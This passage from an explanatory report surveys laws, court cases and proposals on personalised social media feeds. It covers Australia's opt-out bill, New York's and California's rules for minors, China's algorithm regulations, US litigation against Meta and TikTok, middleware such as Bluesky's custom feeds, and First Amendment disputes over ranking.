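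It is also unclear how many people will opt out. In the survey cited in the first section, only one in five said they would, and Lisa Harrison warns in eNCA's report that those who do will have a feed that feels "quieter than the one they left". According to Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, most experts would have preferred personalised ranking only for people who ask for it. Rintoul reports in *Social media laws* that Wells rejected that option. A notification should still lead more people to opt out than a setting buried in a menu would, because everyone has to deal with it at least once.

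The Greens, whose votes the government needed in the Senate, secured an increase in the law's maximum penalty from A$109 million to 5% of a company's global revenue, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). For a company with annual revenue of US$200 billion, roughly Meta's size, that would be US$10 billion. Legal academics quoted in So's *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (2026) also expect the law to let individuals sue over harm from a platform's design.

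New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act bars platforms from giving anyone under 18 an "addictive feed" or sending them night-time notifications without a parent's verified consent. The state published its final rules on 28 July 2026, and they take effect on 25 January 2027. According to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*, a feed is addictive if it selects or orders users' posts based on information persistently linked to the user or their device, or on the user's past behavior. Search results and posts the user expressly requested don't count. The law applies to a platform if its monthly users spend at least 20% of their time on such feeds, so it could miss a messaging app whose users spend five minutes of each hour on a feed.

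New York bans personalised feeds for children by default, however well the system is trained, and nobody has to show that a particular feed is addictive in the ordinary sense. The ban would cover a system trained to predict which videos a teenager would call worth their time, like those in the section on training, as well as one trained on clicks, because both use the teenager's past behaviour. It probably would not cover a bridging-based feed that showed everyone the same posts.

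That cuts the link between a child's behaviour and the child's feed. As with Europe's feeds without profiling, popular posts can still become more popular, and a child can still follow ever more accounts on one theme. The chronological-feed experiments suggest that children might spend less time online, but those experiments tested adults.

California passed a similar law in 2024. Platforms must get a parent's consent before giving personalised feeds to users they know are minors, and from 1 January 2027 they must also work out who is a minor. New York's rules already specify how. A user who claims to be over 17 might have to show an identity document, submit a photograph or video, or let the company cross-check an email address and phone number, according to PoliticsNY's *Hochul and AG James announce final rules* (2026). Companies must offer at least one method that doesn't require a government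 document. Adults will therefore have to give up some privacy to keep the feed they have now.

Both states' laws face court challenges. In late November, NetChoice, a trade group for large internet companies, asked a federal judge to block New York's rules before they take effect, as *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026) reports.

### China's rules

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. Companies must tell people that an algorithm is choosing what they see, give them a convenient way to turn it off, and let them choose or delete the tags that describe their interests. Someone whose feed had filled with dieting videos could delete the "dieting" tag and keep their other recommendations, instead of turning the algorithm off entirely. However, a system that kept learning from viewing time might soon infer the interest again.

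The rules also forbid models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Companies whose services could sway public opinion must register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Its first public list, in August 2022, had 30 algorithms, including some from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, with only brief descriptions of how each worked.

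Other provisions have little to do with feedback loops. Companies must promote "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy", official terms for material the Communist Party approves of, and display it in prominent places such as the opening screen and lists of trending topics. The document therefore gives both users and the state more control over feeds.

There is little independent evidence on whether the rules made feeds less narrow or less compulsive. The regulator evidently didn't think they had solved those problems, because in November 2024 it started a campaign against "information cocoons" and algorithms that encourage addiction. Someone who can decide what a feed promotes can also be wrong about what the recommender will learn from it. The bedtime reminders described in the section on real feeds ran on a Chinese platform two months after the rules took effect, and promoting them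 for a week kept people up later.

### Age limits

Age limits keep some people out of the feedback loop but don't change it for everyone else. Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s has hardly reduced use (see the section on mental health). The share of children on at least one restricted platform was 81% after three months, down from 86%, according to figures from the eSafety Commissioner, which enforces the ban, reported by Bradbury (2026) in *The push to stop algorithms controlling social media feeds has begun*.

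The British government plans a similar ban. *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that Parliament could pass it by the end of the year and that it would take effect next spring. The same report says that France's parliament approved a ban for under-15s in July, but that the Constitutional Council stopped it over freedom of expression, privacy and the method of checking ages.

Australia has since tied its age limit more closely to the algorithm. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Updates to social media minimum age rules* lists the features that define a restricted platform: recommender systems that use a person's account, endless feeds, displayed "likes", and time-limited posts such as disappearing stories. A service without any of them would apparently fall outside the ban, which gives companies a reason to build a plainer version for teenagers. The September draft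 of the duty of care would also stop social media services from offering such features to under-16s, even those without an account, according to Mallesons' *Digital Duty of Care*, a law firm's analysis. That would close a gap, because children can watch recommended videos on some sites without logging in.

### What American courts have decided about ranking

In the United States, a 1996 law called Section 230 protects websites from liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs have therefore challenged the design of social media apps instead of particular posts.

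In the best-known case, a 20-year-old woman identified as K.G.M. sued Meta and Google in Los Angeles. She said the design of their apps had made her dependent on them since childhood, and that beauty filters and recommended posts had worsened her distress about her appearance. She developed body dysmorphia and depression and, according to some testimony, had used social media for up to 16 hours a day. In March 2026, a jury found both companies liable and awarded her $6 million. The companies disputed the verdict.

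This was a test case for many similar claims, so it matters more than the sum suggests. But because the jury considered the design of the apps as a whole, its verdict doesn't show how much of the harm it attributed to ranking rather than to filters, notifications or endless scrolling. A company trying to avoid a similar verdict couldn't tell from this one which feature to change first.

In 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge overseeing a large group of related lawsuits, considered the features separately. She ruled that Section 230 barred product-defect claims over endless feeds and over the use of algorithms to promote addictive engagement, which is central to the runaway-loop argument. She allowed claims over other things, such as weak parental controls and age checks.

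The states' case against Meta might have tested the point further, but Meta settled during the trial. The trial was about whether Meta had hidden or played down harm to minors, according to Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*, so the states' main complaint was about what Meta told the public. On 26 August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories (News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026)). That is a little over 1% of the $1.4 trillion that four states, including California and Colorado, had sought. A separate agreement for Texas brings the total to about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

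Meta also agreed to let teenagers choose a feed that isn't personalised and to set a default limit of two hours a day. The limit will probably affect more teenagers, because it applies unless someone changes it. *Meta will pay up to $18 billion to settle states' lawsuit* (Holt, 2026) reports that Meta has urged YouTube and TikTok to adopt time limits too. Presumably, Meta doesn't want to lose teenagers to rivals without them. TikTok has settled with Alabama, which sued it in 2025 over harm to children. Settlements like these can change an app for millions of people, but they don't determine whether engagement-based ranking is unlawful.

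Two bills in Congress would regulate feeds. The Kids Online Safety Act would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors and let them opt out of personalised recommendations. It left a Senate committee on 5 August 2026, but The Record reported that it was unlikely to pass this session because legislators still disagreed about whether to make companies prevent foreseeable harm. The Algorithm Accountability Act, which Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly introduced in November 2025, is narrower and targets recommendation algorithms more directly. It would let people sue a large platform whose algorithm caused an injury or death that the company should have foreseen, and Section 230 would no longer protect a company that had failed to take reasonable care. The bill would exempt chronological feeds.

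Lawsuits are a poor way to deal with small effects spread over many people. If a feed made ten million users slightly more hostile to their political opponents, none of them would have much of a claim. A severe injury to one teenager is easier to bring to court, but the lawyers have to show that the feed caused it, and one person's history is rarely enough to show that, as the section on real feeds explained.

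### Letting someone else do the ranking

Another approach would keep personalised feeds but end each platform's monopoly on ranking. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford University promoted one such proposal, known as middleware, in 2020. The platform would still store the posts and run the network, but outside companies or charities would supply the ranking. A user might choose a newspaper's ranking for politics and a hobby club's for everything else.

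Bluesky, a social network similar to X, already works partly in this way. Anyone with some technical skill can run a custom feed. When a user opens the feed, its operator's server sends the app an ordered list of post identifiers, and the app fetches and displays those posts. The operator can choose posts by any method, from "newest posts that mention birds" to a trained model.

Users had created tens of thousands of these feeds by 2024, but that count doesn't measure how many people read them, and a few popular ones could account for most of the use. The evidence on defaults in the section on training suggests that most people will stay with whatever the app shows first. Middleware on a larger platform would probably face the same problem, so whoever chose the starting feed would keep much of the power.

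Middleware also doesn't remove feedback loops. Likes on Bluesky are public, so an operator could train a feed on them and create the same kind of loop found on other platforms, but users could leave that feed without leaving their friends. An operator funded by subscriptions would have less reason to maximise time spent than one funded by advertising, though it would still want people to renew. Some people would also choose a feed because it confirmed their political views.

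The large platforms have little reason to allow any of this. In 2024 Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, asked a federal court to rule that he could release a browser extension for unfollowing everyone on Facebook at once, which would leave the feed almost empty. A judge dismissed the case that November, mainly because he had not yet built the tool. A law could require platforms to give outside companies access, but it would have to address privacy, because a company needs to see someone's feed to rank it, including posts that friends meant only for friends.

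### Is a ranking speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to control speech. If a ranked feed counts as the platform's speech, a law that forces the platform to change the ranking could be unconstitutional.

The Supreme Court came close to deciding this in *Moody v. NetChoice* in July 2024. Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how platforms could remove or demote posts, after complaints that they silenced conservatives. The court sent both cases back to lower courts for a fuller analysis. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression when it compiles a feed according to its own standards for posts, much as a newspaper editor does when choosing articles. She said the ruling did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that an algorithm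 that simply shows people what it predicts they will like might have weaker protection.

Eight weeks later, a federal appeals court used the same reasoning against a platform. Nylah Anderson, who was ten, had died after copying a "blackout challenge" video that TikTok recommended to her. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, the court concluded that if a platform's selection of posts is its own speech, Section 230 doesn't protect the recommendation, because it covers only other people's speech. The ruling allowed her mother's lawsuit to go ahead. On this view, a company can't call its ranking an editorial choice when a state tries to regulate it and somebody else's speech when a parent sues. Another appeals court disagreed in February 2025, ruling that Section 230 did cover Facebook's algorithm in a case connected with the 2015 Charleston church massacre.

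In the most relevant ruling for feeds, a federal appeals court refused in September 2025 to block most of California's law. NetChoice had challenged the restriction on personalised feeds as a whole. The judges thought the outcome depended on how each feed worked, since some might express a platform's views while others only reflected what users did. However, they blocked a provision that would have hidden the number of likes on posts from minors by default. Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately over their own feeds.

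Under this distinction, a feed trained only on clicks would have the weakest claim to protection, while a company that also demoted tabloid videos or promoted expert advice would have a stronger one, because those are judgements about content. That seems fair to companies that take editorial responsibility, but a company could add a token quality rating mainly to strengthen its position in court. In practice, hardly any large feed responds to behaviour alone. X filters out posts that may break its rules, and YouTube has paid people to rate videos.

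Supporters of regulation reply that a state can regulate a feed's design without restricting its content. New York's rule applies equally to a cooking video and a campaign speech. It restricts the use of a child's data, and the child can still search for either one or follow whoever posted it. NetChoice's members could answer that a feed mainly chooses which of millions of posts a person sees, and that a teenager interested in chess would find fewer videos about it without personalisation.

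The design argument is strongest for rules on autoplay and endless scrolling, which work the same way whatever the videos are about, and fairly strong for a ban on using personal data. It is weaker when a rule singles out a subject, for example by limiting repeated videos about dieting but not football. But the evidence of harm from repetition mostly concerns particular subjects, so the legally safest rules may miss the most worrying feeds, or restrict many harmless ones to reach them.

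Warning labels raise a different problem because they make companies carry the government's message. NetChoice sued over New York's labelling law on 13 November 2026, and a court has already blocked a similar measure in Colorado, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*.

### Could governments steer the feeds?

Angus Taylor, Australia's opposition leader, called the Digital Duty of Care bill "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The American ambassador, David Brat, warned that vaguely defined harms and heavy fines would lead platforms to censor lawful speech. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had answered such criticism in September, saying that the choice of feeds was about "giving people control", not the government.

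Albanese's reply works for the choice of feeds, since letting users switch recommendations off gives ministers no influence over which posts appear. It works less well for the rest of the law. The duty to protect under-18s covers content that promotes "hostile ideas about women and gender equality", and people disagree about what counts as hostile. A company facing a fine of 5% of its revenue might remove anything doubtful. In its impact assessment, summarised in the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026), the government accepts that some services may moderate more strictly than intended and proposes to address this through official guidance.

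The September draft would also let the minister add new kinds of harmful material. Mallesons notes that Parliament could overturn such a decision, but that a company could challenge it in court only for a legal error, not because it was unwise. A later government would inherit this power and could use it against its critics, even if the government that wrote the law has no interest in doing so.

Governments of different kinds have already tried to influence feeds. China's rules do so openly. Texas and Florida wanted platforms to carry more of the posts their legislators thought platforms were suppressing, and Congress forced a change in TikTok's ownership partly because it feared Beijing could secretly influence the app's feed. But unregulated feeds can be political too, because a platform's owner can change the ranking weights overnight without telling anyone.

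Some forms of oversight are harder to abuse because they give officials little say over which opinions spread. Examples include rules that let users turn personalisation off or make companies publish the results of their own experiments. The Australian draft includes one such power, which would let the eSafety Commissioner approve researchers to run sock-puppet accounts and obtain platforms' data. Researchers could use that access to check for rabbit holes and for political steering, whether the company or the government was behind it.
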